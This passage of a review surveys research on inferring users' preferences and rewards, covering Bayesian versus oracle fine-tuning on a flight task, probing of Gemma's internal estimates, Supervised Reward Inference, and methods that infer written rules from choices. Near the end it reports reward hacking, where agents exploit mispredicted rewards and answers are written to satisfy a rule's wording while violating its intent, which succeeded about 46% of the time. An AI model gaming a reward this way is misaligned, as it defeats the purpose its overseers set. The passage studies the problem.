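Before any choice, the average weights are −0.5 on duration and −0.75 on price. They give Flight 1 a reward of −0.475, Flight 2 −0.40 and Flight 3 −0.925, so the program recommends Flight 2. That recommendation is wrong if the user is the bargain hunter, but she would lose less reward by taking Flight 2 than the hurried traveller would by taking Flight 1.

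Now the user chooses Flight 2. The hurried traveller would certainly have done so and the bargain hunter certainly wouldn't, so:

P(hurried | Flight 2) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

One choice raises the probability to 100% because the program assumes that users always pick their best flight. If a user picked her best flight 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, the probability would be 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or about 95%. A later choice that favored the bargain hunter just as strongly would bring it back to 50%.

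With 624 possible users, the uncertainty lasts longer. Five choices among three flights have only 3^5 = 243 possible outcomes, too few to identify every user. The Bayesian Assistant is therefore right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

### Little improvement after the first choice

Qiu and colleagues tested eight language models that had no special training. They also had 720 people play the assistant for a sample of 48 simulated users.

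| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

The three smallest models stayed close to chance. People improved by 8 points, more than any model except Llama 3 70B, but they too finished far below the Bayesian Assistant. Changing the prompt did little for Gemma 2 9B, which scored 39% when told to reason step by step, 36% when the flights appeared as plain numbers, and 37% after 30 rounds instead of five.

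Within each family, the larger model improved more. All eight models predate the current generation, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether their findings on training extend to larger models or reasoning models, so the flat scores are weak evidence about the systems people use in 2026.

The untuned models had expectations about users. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes them as often falling back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. The simulated users were as likely to want expensive flights as cheap ones, so a rule like this didn't help. But when the researchers kept only the simulated users whose preferences matched those of real people, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 37% to about 60%.

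In another test, real people stated their preferences and then chose flights for five rounds, and the models had to predict which new flights each person's stated preferences favored. Untuned Gemma got worse as it saw more choices, but it did better than its fine-tuned versions before seeing any, so an experiment that measured only first recommendations would have rated it the best learner.

### Putting the preferences into words

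To make a good recommendation, the assistant must infer the weights and then apply them to three new flights. Qiu and colleagues separated these steps by asking each model to rate the user's preference for each feature from 1 to 5. A program then chose the flight that best fitted those ratings.

With this method, accuracy rose from 37% to 48% for Gemma 2 9B, from 38% to 47% for Llama 3 8B, from 42% to 50% for GPT-4.1 Mini and from 51% to 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but fell slightly for Qwen 2.5 7B. Most of the models had evidently learned a little more about the user than their recommendations reflected.

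Gemma 2 9B also received the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs in words, as a list of probabilities for each preference. It no longer had to infer the preferences, yet its recommendations were right only 38% of the time. When it read the list and rated the preferences, and the program chose the flight from those ratings, accuracy was 62%, well below the 81% that the program achieves using the original probabilities.

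Gemma's low score in the main test therefore doesn't measure inference alone, since it could hardly use the answer even when given it. A list of percentages is an awkward way to describe a preference, and a plain sentence might have worked better. Weighing four numbers against each other is also harder than spotting a repeated offer in the negotiations of Kwon and colleagues.

### Training on true choices or on educated guesses

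Qiu and colleagues next fine-tuned the three smallest models on 6,240 five-round conversations, ten for each simulated user. They prepared the conversations in two versions:

- In oracle teaching, the assistant always recommends the flight that the user is about to choose, as if it could read her mind.
- In Bayesian teaching, the assistant makes the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which are often wrong in the early rounds.

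The user reveals her true choice after each recommendation in both versions, and the model trains only on the assistant's lines. The table shows accuracy after one round and after five.

| Model | Untuned | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

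Both kinds of training taught the models to improve from round to round, but training on the Bayesian Assistant's educated guesses worked better than training on the right answers. The example with two users suggests why. Before the first choice, the conversations with the bargain hunter and the hurried traveller are identical. Oracle teaching gives Flight 1 as the answer in one and Flight 2 in the other, and the model can't tell from the text which to expect. The Bayesian Assistant recommends Flight 2 in both, because its recommendation depends only on what the conversation has revealed so far. The model can therefore learn the rule behind the recommendation.

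In principle, the contradictions in oracle teaching average out. The cross-entropy penalty is lowest when the model gives each flight the probability that a user with this history would choose it, which is also the probability given by Bayes' rule. With unlimited data, a flexible enough model should therefore learn to update correctly from true choices too, and Bayesian teaching would only be faster. But Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they fine-tuned on more examples, so it's unclear how much data true choices would need.

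They tested two other explanations with Gemma 2 9B. One was that mistakes in the training data prevent the model from memorising it. To check this, they replaced 40% of the oracle's answers with random wrong ones, which is about how often the Bayesian Assistant is wrong. Accuracy dropped to 45%, so the mistakes have to be sensible ones.

The other was that the Bayesian Assistant starts from the correct prior, because it treats all 624 users as equally likely, which they are. When it used a prior taken from Gemma instead, the fine-tuned model's score fell from 76% to 71%, and with the opposite of Gemma's prior it fell to 66%. That is still better than the 61% from oracle teaching, but the advantage is only a third as large. The method therefore benefits considerably from a correct prior, but the distribution of real users' preferences is usually unknown.

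A further experiment trained Gemma to state the Bayesian Assistant's best estimate of the preferences instead of recommending flights. Its stated preferences led to the right flight 79% of the time, but its own recommendations were right only 55% of the time. Training on both tasks raised the accuracy of its recommendations to 78%, while the accuracy of its stated preferences stayed at 79%. For this model, stating a reward and acting on it were separate skills that each required training.

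### Hotels, shopping and real people

The flights in the test were new, but all 624 preferences had appeared in training, so the models might have learned those preferences instead of a general way to update. Qiu and colleagues therefore tested the same models, without more training, on two other tasks. One was choosing hotels by distance, price, rating and amenities. The other was choosing real products from an online shop for users with goals such as "machine washable" or "size XL". The table shows accuracy after five rounds.

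| Task and model | Untuned | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Gemma | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels, Llama | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels, Qwen | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Shopping, Gemma | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Shopping, Llama | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Shopping, Qwen | 43% | 66% | 69% |

With Bayesian teaching, Gemma still learned from choices in a setting it had never seen, as its accuracy on hotels rose from 53% after the first round to 66% after the fifth. Shopping is the more useful test, because nobody can list all the preferences a shopper might have and a Bayesian Assistant would be very hard to write. Models trained directly on shopping conversations did better still, at 81% to 84%. For Qwen, the two kinds of teaching showed no statistically significant difference on shopping.

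The untuned Gemma and Llama models had made no real progress with flights, but they did improve at shopping over the five rounds, Gemma from 46% to 54% and Llama from 50% to 59%. A goal such as "machine washable" can appear in the text of the products a user picks, and a language model may detect what those texts have in common. Similarly, Berdica and colleagues found that language models had their clearest advantage in film recommendation when the reward depended on the text.

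With 500 real people as users, Bayesian teaching again beat oracle teaching, but every method was less accurate than with simulated users. People's choices matched their own stated preferences only 60% of the time. Models with Bayesian teaching did better here than the Bayesian Assistant that had taught them. Gemma also outperformed it with simulated users who made mistakes in 10% to 60% of their choices. This is probably because the Bayesian Assistant assumes every choice is free of mistakes, so one careless choice can permanently rule out the true preference. A version that allowed for mistakes, as in the 95% calculation above, would have been a stronger baseline.

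### Looking for the estimate inside the model

A model could make good recommendations without estimating the reward, for example by picking the new flight that most resembles the ones the user chose before. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, looked for such an estimate inside the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained, mainly Gemma 2 9B.

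They first measured how often each version recommended the same flight as the Bayesian Assistant in the fifth round. Gemma did so 84% of the time after Bayesian teaching and 69% after oracle teaching, while the untuned model stayed near the chance level of one third. The Bayesian Assistant itself picks the user's true favourite only 81% of the time, so these figures don't measure accuracy.

Bayes' rule multiplies together the probabilities of the separate choices, so their order doesn't affect the result. *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, notes that real language models only partly meet this condition and that their predictions can depend on the order of the examples. When Tsvilodub and colleagues shuffled the first four rounds, agreement didn't change significantly for either trained version. Untuned Gemma passed this test too, because it was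 near chance in any order. So the test can expose a learner that breaks Bayes' rule, but it can't rule out one that ignores the evidence.

They also replaced some of the user's choices with random ones. One random choice made no significant difference, but with three, agreement fell to about 0.77 after Bayesian teaching and 0.59 after oracle teaching, based on the paper's regression. The researchers had predicted a fall because contradictory choices leave the Bayesian Assistant uncertain, so a small error can change the recommendation. However, almost any imperfect learner would do worse on such evidence.

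Gemma's mistakes were closer to the Bayesian Assistant's ranking after Bayesian teaching than after oracle teaching. When the two disagreed, Gemma gave an average probability of 52% to the Assistant's second choice and 17% to its last after Bayesian teaching, compared with 48% and 26% after oracle teaching. Gemma's uncertainty also followed the Assistant's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 after Bayesian teaching and 0.30 after oracle teaching.

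#### Reading the estimate

Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes to look for the estimate itself. A probe is a linear formula fitted to predict some quantity from a network's activations. These probes predicted the probabilities that the Bayesian Assistant gives to each possible weight after four rounds. The researchers scored the predictions by KL divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is 0 when they match exactly.

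The average divergence was 0.25 after Bayesian teaching and 0.40 after oracle teaching. Always assigning equal probabilities would give a divergence of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature, and the probes on untuned Gemma did little better. In the trained versions, the probes could read the estimate from about the 15th of Gemma's 42 layers onward.

So both trained versions contain information about the hidden reward, and the one trained with Bayesian teaching contains more. But a probe can find information that the model never uses, and recommendations were no closer to the Bayesian Assistant's in conversations where the estimate was more accurate.

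#### Changing the estimate

To test whether Gemma uses the estimate, the researchers changed it and checked whether the recommendations changed. For each feature, they averaged the activations from 500 conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant was most confident of a preference, such as one for short flights. They mixed this average in equal parts with Gemma's activations after the fourth round, at eight layers and 33 positions in the text. They also made the matching change to the Bayesian Assistant's beliefs, which altered the Bayesian Assistant's recommendation in roughly a third of cases.

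Gemma should switch to the same flight in those cases and keep its recommendation in the others. Its score is the average of its success rates on the two groups, so a model that never switches gets 0.5. After Bayesian teaching, Gemma scored 0.77. A random change of the same size had almost no effect, so the result depended on the content of the change and not only its size. After oracle teaching, Gemma scored 0.52 in the paper's main results and 0.54 in the breakdown by feature, which suggests that the oracle-taught model makes little use of its estimate.

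That comparison is a little unfair to oracle teaching, because the researchers chose the layers and positions that worked best for the other version. The effect was weaker in Llama 3 8B and nearly disappeared in Qwen 2.5 7B.

In another test, a program chose the best flight based on the estimate that the probes had read from Gemma. After Bayesian teaching, replacing Gemma's own choices with the program's raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant only from 0.84 to 0.86, so Gemma was already using its estimate about as well as the program could. After oracle teaching, agreement rose from 0.69 to 0.78. By this measure, about half of the 15-point gap between the two versions of Gemma comes from a worse estimate and half from poor use of it. Llama showed the same pattern, but in Qwen the program helped both versions about equally.

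#### Updating or starting again

A learner can keep a running estimate and adjust it after each choice, or it can review all the choices each time it makes a recommendation. Bayes' rule gives the same answer either way. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested which is closer to what Gemma does by blocking some of the connections that carry information from earlier words to later ones.

Agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.56 when each recommendation could draw only on the feedback from the round before, as a running estimate would allow. It fell only to 0.68 when the final recommendation could draw on all the earlier rounds but the intermediate ones could not. Gemma therefore seems to rely more on rereading the conversation than on revising a stored estimate. However, both restrictions lowered agreement, perhaps because Gemma had never trained under them, and the difference between the two was smaller for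 Llama and Qwen.

### Learning what behaviour means from known rewards

A network can also learn to infer rewards without any language. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, collect many tasks whose rewards they know, along with recordings of how a demonstrator behaves in each. One network, f, turns a few recordings τ1, …, τN into a list of numbers that summarises the task. A second network, g, takes this summary and a state s and predicts the reward. Training minimises the average of:

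(g(s, f(τ1, …, τN)) − r(s))²

The networks need only the recordings for a new task, and their weights stay fixed. In this respect, the method resembles using a fine-tuned language model with a new user.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people act almost optimally. Supervised Reward Inference makes no assumption about how behaviour relates to the reward, because it learns the relation from examples. If demonstrators always stop short of what they want, the network can learn to infer a goal beyond the point where they stop. But new demonstrators must behave like those in the training data.

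Squared error is smallest when the prediction is the probability-weighted average of all the rewards that fit the behaviour. The Bayesian Assistant uses the same kind of average to recommend flights. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the predictions approach this average, and an agent that optimises the predicted reward does as well as the recordings allow. Training on true rewards can therefore teach a network Bayesian inference, at least in the limit.

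Oracle teaching fell short of this partly because it used far less data. Schwarzer and colleagues used 12.8 million labels in their main experiments (1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each), while the conversations of Qiu and colleagues contained 31,200 recommendations. Each of the labels also gave the reward for one state, which is more informative than the name of the best of three flights.

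The tests used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point or pick up an object and place it somewhere. In the hardest version, the demonstrator only circled a position offset from the goal. The table shows the fraction of the distance to the goal that the trained agent covered.

| Task | Training tasks | 100 labelled states per task | 10,000 labelled states per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 80 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
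| Reach | 1,280 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Pick and place | 80 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Pick and place | 1,280 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

Agents trained on the true reward scored 0.96 for reaching and 0.90 for picking and placing. Methods that imitate the demonstrator scored 0 or less on both tasks because they copied the circling. The method also worked with gestures. When the demonstrator only reached towards the goal without picking anything up, the agent still learned to pick and place, scoring 0.82.

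Most failures came from gaps in the labels. If the agent later explored a region that the labelled states left out, the network could mistakenly predict high rewards there, and the agent would exploit them, as in Leike and colleagues' Atari experiment.

Applying the method to people's own standards is harder because the training data must pair behaviour with known rewards. A simulator can provide the reward for every state with very little effort, but researchers studying people would have to assign goals and record how participants pursue or signal them. Participants may behave differently when acting out an assigned goal than when pursuing their own.

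## Can the model state the inferred reward as rules, and do they predict as well as a trained reward model?

In the flight task, Gemma did better when it first rated the user's preferences and a program then picked the flight. The researchers had chosen the four features to rate, but nobody has such a list for free text. A language model can read someone's choices and propose the features itself, as rules such as "select the more concise answer". People can read, edit or delete these rules, which they can't do with the weights of a supervised reward model.

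### From choices to rules

In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of rules, called a constitution, and a language model judges answers by it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work backwards from people's choices to the rules. Their method, ICAI, has five steps:

1. A language model sees two answers and which one the person preferred. It proposes rules of ten words or fewer that might explain the choice.
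2. After repeating this for every pair, a program groups rules with similar embeddings.
3. It keeps one rule from each group, picked at random.
4. The language model applies each remaining rule to the training pairs and records whether the rule favours the first answer, the second or neither.
5. The program discards rules that apply to less than 10% of pairs or are wrong more often than right. It then keeps those with the largest surplus of right over wrong verdicts, usually five.

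The language model judges each new pair with the surviving rules in its prompt. It is told to follow the rules where they apply and otherwise choose at random. Testing the rules on pairs not used in any of the five steps shows whether they generalise.

Suppose a person makes these four choices between a chatbot's answers:

| Pair | Preferred answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 words, no hedging | 60 words, hedged |
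| 2 | 35 words, no hedging | 80 words, hedged |
| 3 | 15 words, no hedging | 40 words, hedged |
| 4 | 50 words, no hedging | 90 words, hedged |

"Prefers shorter answers" and "prefers answers without hedging" both predict all four pairs correctly, so neither rule can be ruled out. More pairs like these would not separate them. The overlap is expected, because phrases such as "it may depend on" make an answer longer. This is the same reward ambiguity as in the example of the pedestrians who always had dogs.

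A fifth pair separates the two rules by setting a hedged 25-word answer against an unhedged 70-word one. Someone who cares only about brevity would pick the hedged answer, and someone who cares only about avoiding hedges would pick the longer one. If a person cares about both, their choice shows only which matters more in this pair. A judge with both rules in its prompt would face the same conflict, and a plain list of rules gives no way to resolve it.

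### Sixty-five pairs, with and without rules

Findeis and colleagues tested ICAI on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each judged by four people. GPT-4o wrote rules from 65 training pairs, then used them to judge 65 other pairs. The researchers also fine-tuned PairRM, a reward model with 400 million weights, on the same training pairs, keeping 10 of them for validation.

Both sides of the comparison use the same labels, but GPT-4o is a far larger model with different pretraining. As a further control, the researchers reversed every label, so the worse answer counted as preferred.

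| Judge | Original labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the inferred rules | 68.5% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o without rules | 72.6% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o without rules, verdicts flipped | 28.0% | 72.3% |
| PairRM as released | 64.6% | 35.4% |
| PairRM tuned on the same pairs | 69.2% | 38.5% |

With the original labels, the scores of the rules and the tuned reward model differed by less than one test pair. But GPT-4o scored higher without any rules. It already favoured the answers that most people favour, so the 68.5% score with the rules is not evidence that they captured anything about these annotators.

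The reversed labels are a stronger test, as they were for Hong and colleagues' reward model. The rules raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about 40 points, while fine-tuning barely changed PairRM's. Another table in the paper reports 46.6% accuracy for the fine-tuned PairRM, still below chance. Text in a prompt can evidently override a judge's usual preferences with far fewer examples than this kind of fine-tuning requires.

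However, a judge that flipped its verdicts would have scored 72.3%, so the rules were less useful for prediction than knowing that the labels were reversed. The best set of rules included "contains incorrect or nonsensical logic" and "uses simpler, less engaging language". Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few such rules can make the model adopt an opposite persona, which it then also uses to judge pairs that no rule covers.

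The result also depended on the judge. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached only 39.5% with rules that GPT-4o had written. The gap narrowed with 324 training pairs instead of 65, where GPT-4o scored 61.5% and the tuned PairRM 50.0%. When the researchers skipped testing the rules (steps 4 and 5) and picked them at random, accuracy on reversed labels fell from 66% to 41%.

Findeis and colleagues tested whether ICAI can recover preferences that a model neither shares nor opposes. They used three arbitrary preferences, with ten pairs for each: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices matched 86.7% of the labels with the inferred rules and 37.8% without any rules. However, the test used the same 30 pairs that produced the rules, and the tuned PairRM scored 100% on them, possibly by memorising them.

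The inferred rules correctly mention cats and lemon, but the best set favours blue, which contradicts the paper's description of the data. Since that set reproduced 29 of the 30 labels, the data probably did favour blue and the description has the colours reversed. A reader can find this discrepancy by reading the rules, but not by inspecting PairRM's weights.

### Seventy pairs against 26 million

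*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Auto-Rubric. For each pair of answers, Qwen3-32B writes a rubric, or set of marking criteria, and uses it to judge the pair. If it picks the wrong answer, it revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times.

This check is weaker than it looks because the model knows the right answer while it revises, and a wrong explanation can pass as easily as a true one. On human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3, 86% of first attempts passed, and about 96% passed after revision.

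Auto-Rubric then selects a varied subset of the criteria. If E is the table of their embeddings, with one column per rule, and n is the number of rules, the program tries to maximise the coding rate:

C = ½ · log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

The determinant (det) grows as the embeddings point in more varied directions, and ε is a constant, here 0.5. For embeddings of length 1, a single rule has C = 0.80. Adding an unrelated rule raises C to 1.10, but adding an exact copy leaves it at 0.80. If the set already has two unrelated rules, adding a copy of either lowers C to 1.07. Xie and colleagues stopped after 70 pairs, when new rules no longer added enough variety. They arranged the remaining rules, about 60, under five headings.

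They tested the rules on four public benchmarks for reward models. The table shows the results with Qwen3-8B as the judge, along with two trained reward models of the same size.

| Judge | RewardBench 2 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 74.4% | 81.8% |
| Five labelled pairs in the prompt | 72.6% | 79.3% |
| Hand-written instructions from Arena-Hard | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| ICAI rules | 79.7% | 84.5% |
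| Auto-Rubric rules | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 82.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 86.5% | 90.9% |

The paper emphasises that rules drawn from 70 pairs beat a reward model trained on 26 million, about 370,000 times as many. The comparison does not include a reward model trained on the same 70 pairs. Without rules, Qwen3-8B used none of these pairs and was already level with the first Skywork model on average, so by the paper's reasoning it would have reduced the data requirement to zero. The second Skywork model beat every rule-guided version of Qwen3-8B by more than six points.

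The rules themselves added 2.8 points on average and 6.5 on RewardBench 2. Those gains are well beyond the variation between runs, and the same judge did worse when it was given five labelled pairs instead. Rules also helped the larger Qwen3-32B, by 3.8 points on average. But they improved the RewardBench 2 score of Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker judge than Qwen3-8B, by only 1.6 points.

Rules picked at random from the pool gave Qwen3-32B about half of its gain on RewardBench 2, so almost any sensible checklist seems to help the judge. The five headings support this reading, since they cover factual accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, completeness and faithfulness to context, all of which a model trained to be a helpful assistant already favours. The rules may therefore mainly prompt it to check each one.

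With Qwen3-8B, rules derived from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored the answers, averaged 84.4%, about the same as rules derived from HelpSteer3's human labels. We might expect a larger difference if the rules had captured something particular to HelpSteer3's annotators. However, the benchmarks measure general answer quality, so their results would reflect shared standards more than individual ones.

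Xie and colleagues also used the rule-guided judge to label training data for another language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On Arena-Hard, the resulting model won 54.2% of comparisons against a reference model, about the same as the 55.1% for a model trained with Skywork's labels. After a correction for style, the model trained with the judge's labels won 57.0% and the one trained with Skywork's labels won 50.3%. The Skywork-trained model had apparently won some of its comparisons through style, including longer answers. The Skywork figures come from an earlier paper, so the two training runs may have differed in other ways.

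### Who settles a conflict between rules?

When two rules disagree, a prompted judge decides by itself which one matters more. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects the verdicts. They compared a language model that read the rules with a simple majority vote among the rules that applied, across three datasets and six sets of models.

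The language model and the vote picked the same answer only 73% of the time. The language model matched 64.5% of held-out labels and the vote matched 60.7%, so the model was using something that wasn't in the list. Models also interpreted individual rules differently. When two models both judged that a rule applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured 73% of the time, while a single model agreed with itself 81% of the time.

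Clifford and colleagues then built ICAI+, which drops weak rules early and rewrites mediocre ones using pairs they predicted correctly or incorrectly. The majority vote's accuracy rose to 64.6%, close to the language model judge's 65.5%, and the two methods now agreed 78% of the time. Clearer rules thus left less for the judge to decide, but the judge's accuracy improved by only one point, well within the margin of error.

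Another solution is to give each rule a weight. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a method for judging generated images, fits the weights by logistic regression with a penalty that removes most of the rules. The result is again the linear reward w · φ, with the rules as features. In the two-rule example, the fifth pair would help determine whether length or hedging gets the larger weight.

*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) made the broadest of these comparisons. From each of four preference datasets, it used 1,000 pairs to derive rules and 3,000 others to test them. The first set of rules had a problem that also arises in the two-rule example. A feature such as length can distinguish the answers in many pairs even though the shorter answer is preferred only half the time. The researchers therefore kept only the rules that usually favoured the preferred answer.

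This raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%, averaged over three judges and two versions of the prompt. Auto-Rubric scored 68.7% in the same audit, so the newer method did not improve on it. The audit compares only rule sets, so it does not show how well a reward model trained on the same 1,000 pairs would do.

*C2* (2026) trains two reward models on the same 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. One learns to reason about the pairs alone, and the other also sees helpful and misleading rules that a language model wrote for each pair. With Qwen3-8B, the model trained with rules averaged 78.5%. The model trained without them matched this when it was given rules written by Qwen3-32B, a model four times larger. But these rules apply to one question at a time, so they don't describe what a person wants in general.

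### Rules for one person

Most people will supply only a few comparisons. Findeis and colleagues wrote rules for two Chatbot Arena users, one with 12 comparisons and one with nine, and tested the rules on the same comparisons used to write them. On average, the rules helped GPT-4o predict about one more choice correctly for the first user and half a choice more for the second.

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea on new choices from hundreds of people. Users typically supplied 5 to 15 choices between two answers. The language model first guesses which answer the user preferred and why, and the program discards the explanation if the guess is wrong. The model then uses the explanations that best predict some of the user's other choices to write a short description of the user, called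 a persona. The final prompt combines the persona with the most informative of the user's past choices.

The table compares this with reward models fitted to individuals, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. PRISM is a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics.

| Judge | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, nothing about the user | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
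| Prompted, persona only | 59.2% | 53.7% | 55.0% | 53.8% |
| Prompted, past choices only | 55.1% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Prompted, both | 61.6% | 62.0% | 55.2% | 57.0% |
| Best fitted personal model | 56.7% | 58.1% | 58.2% | 55.7% |
| Fitted general model | 68.3% | 71.5% | 64.3% | 63.5% |

The full prompt beat the best fitted personal model in three of the four columns, though the margins of error on Arena are four points or more. With the larger Llama, adding the persona didn't help, since past choices alone did as well or better. Ryan and colleagues suggest that examples convey details that a persona leaves out.

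The general reward model was much more accurate, although it didn't adapt to individuals. It had trained on the full dataset of tens of thousands of comparisons, mostly from other people. The result suggests that much of what looks like personal taste is shared, and that a few personal examples could not make up for the lack of that data. The test also put prompted judges at a disadvantage, because the researchers had kept only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed, which would push such judges' accuracy towards 50%.

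People also reveal preferences when they edit a draft. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) infers a written description of the user's preferences from these edits and uses it to write the next draft. Its method, CIPHER, beat its baselines on two writing tasks, but GPT-4 simulated the user, so the preferences may have been unusually easy for another language model to describe.

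### What a successful rule reveals about the person

A rule can predict choices without being the reason for them. With AlpacaEval's original labels, the best set of ICAI rules began with "select the response that includes redundant information". The annotators probably didn't want redundancy, but longer answers may have contained more of what they did want.

The prompt also influenced the wording of the rules. Findeis and colleagues used two prompts in step 1 to get more varied rules, and one told the model that the annotator was looking for bad answers. A preference for thorough answers could therefore be listed as a preference for redundant ones. The researchers caution that their rules only correlate with the labels, and that quite different rule sets may explain the same data equally well.

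Xie and colleagues ran Auto-Rubric five times on different samples. Each run produced a different set of rules, but the standard deviation of accuracy on each benchmark was less than half a percentage point. The choice of set therefore matters little for prediction, but we can't use accuracy to work out which set best describes what the annotators valued.

A better check is to compare the rules with what people say they want. PRISM's users wrote a sentence or two about what they wanted before they began. Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona strongly matched its user's description. For personas from the 70B Llama, the answer was yes 56% of the time, but it was also yes 46% to 47% of the time for randomly chosen users, so most of the apparent agreement came from descriptions that would fit almost anyone.

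*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) similarly compared rules learned from experts' comments with reference rules in six fields. Repeatedly revising the learned rules improved the overall match in four of the fields. Revision mostly helped by covering more of the reference rules, but it sometimes also added inappropriate ones.

Poor rules can mislead a careful reader too. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people judged 100 pairs and were right 92% of the time with rules written by people, but only 61% with rules from Gemini. Gemini's own accuracy fell similarly, from 83% to 54%, so the errors came mainly from the rules rather than from whoever applied them.

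An agent trained on the rules will also look for answers that satisfy their wording but not their purpose. Roy and colleagues measured this risk by having a language model read each rule and write answers designed to exploit it. About 46% of the attempts received a high score while violating the rule's intent. Rewriting the rules, for instance by stating what not to reward, reduced that share to 36%.
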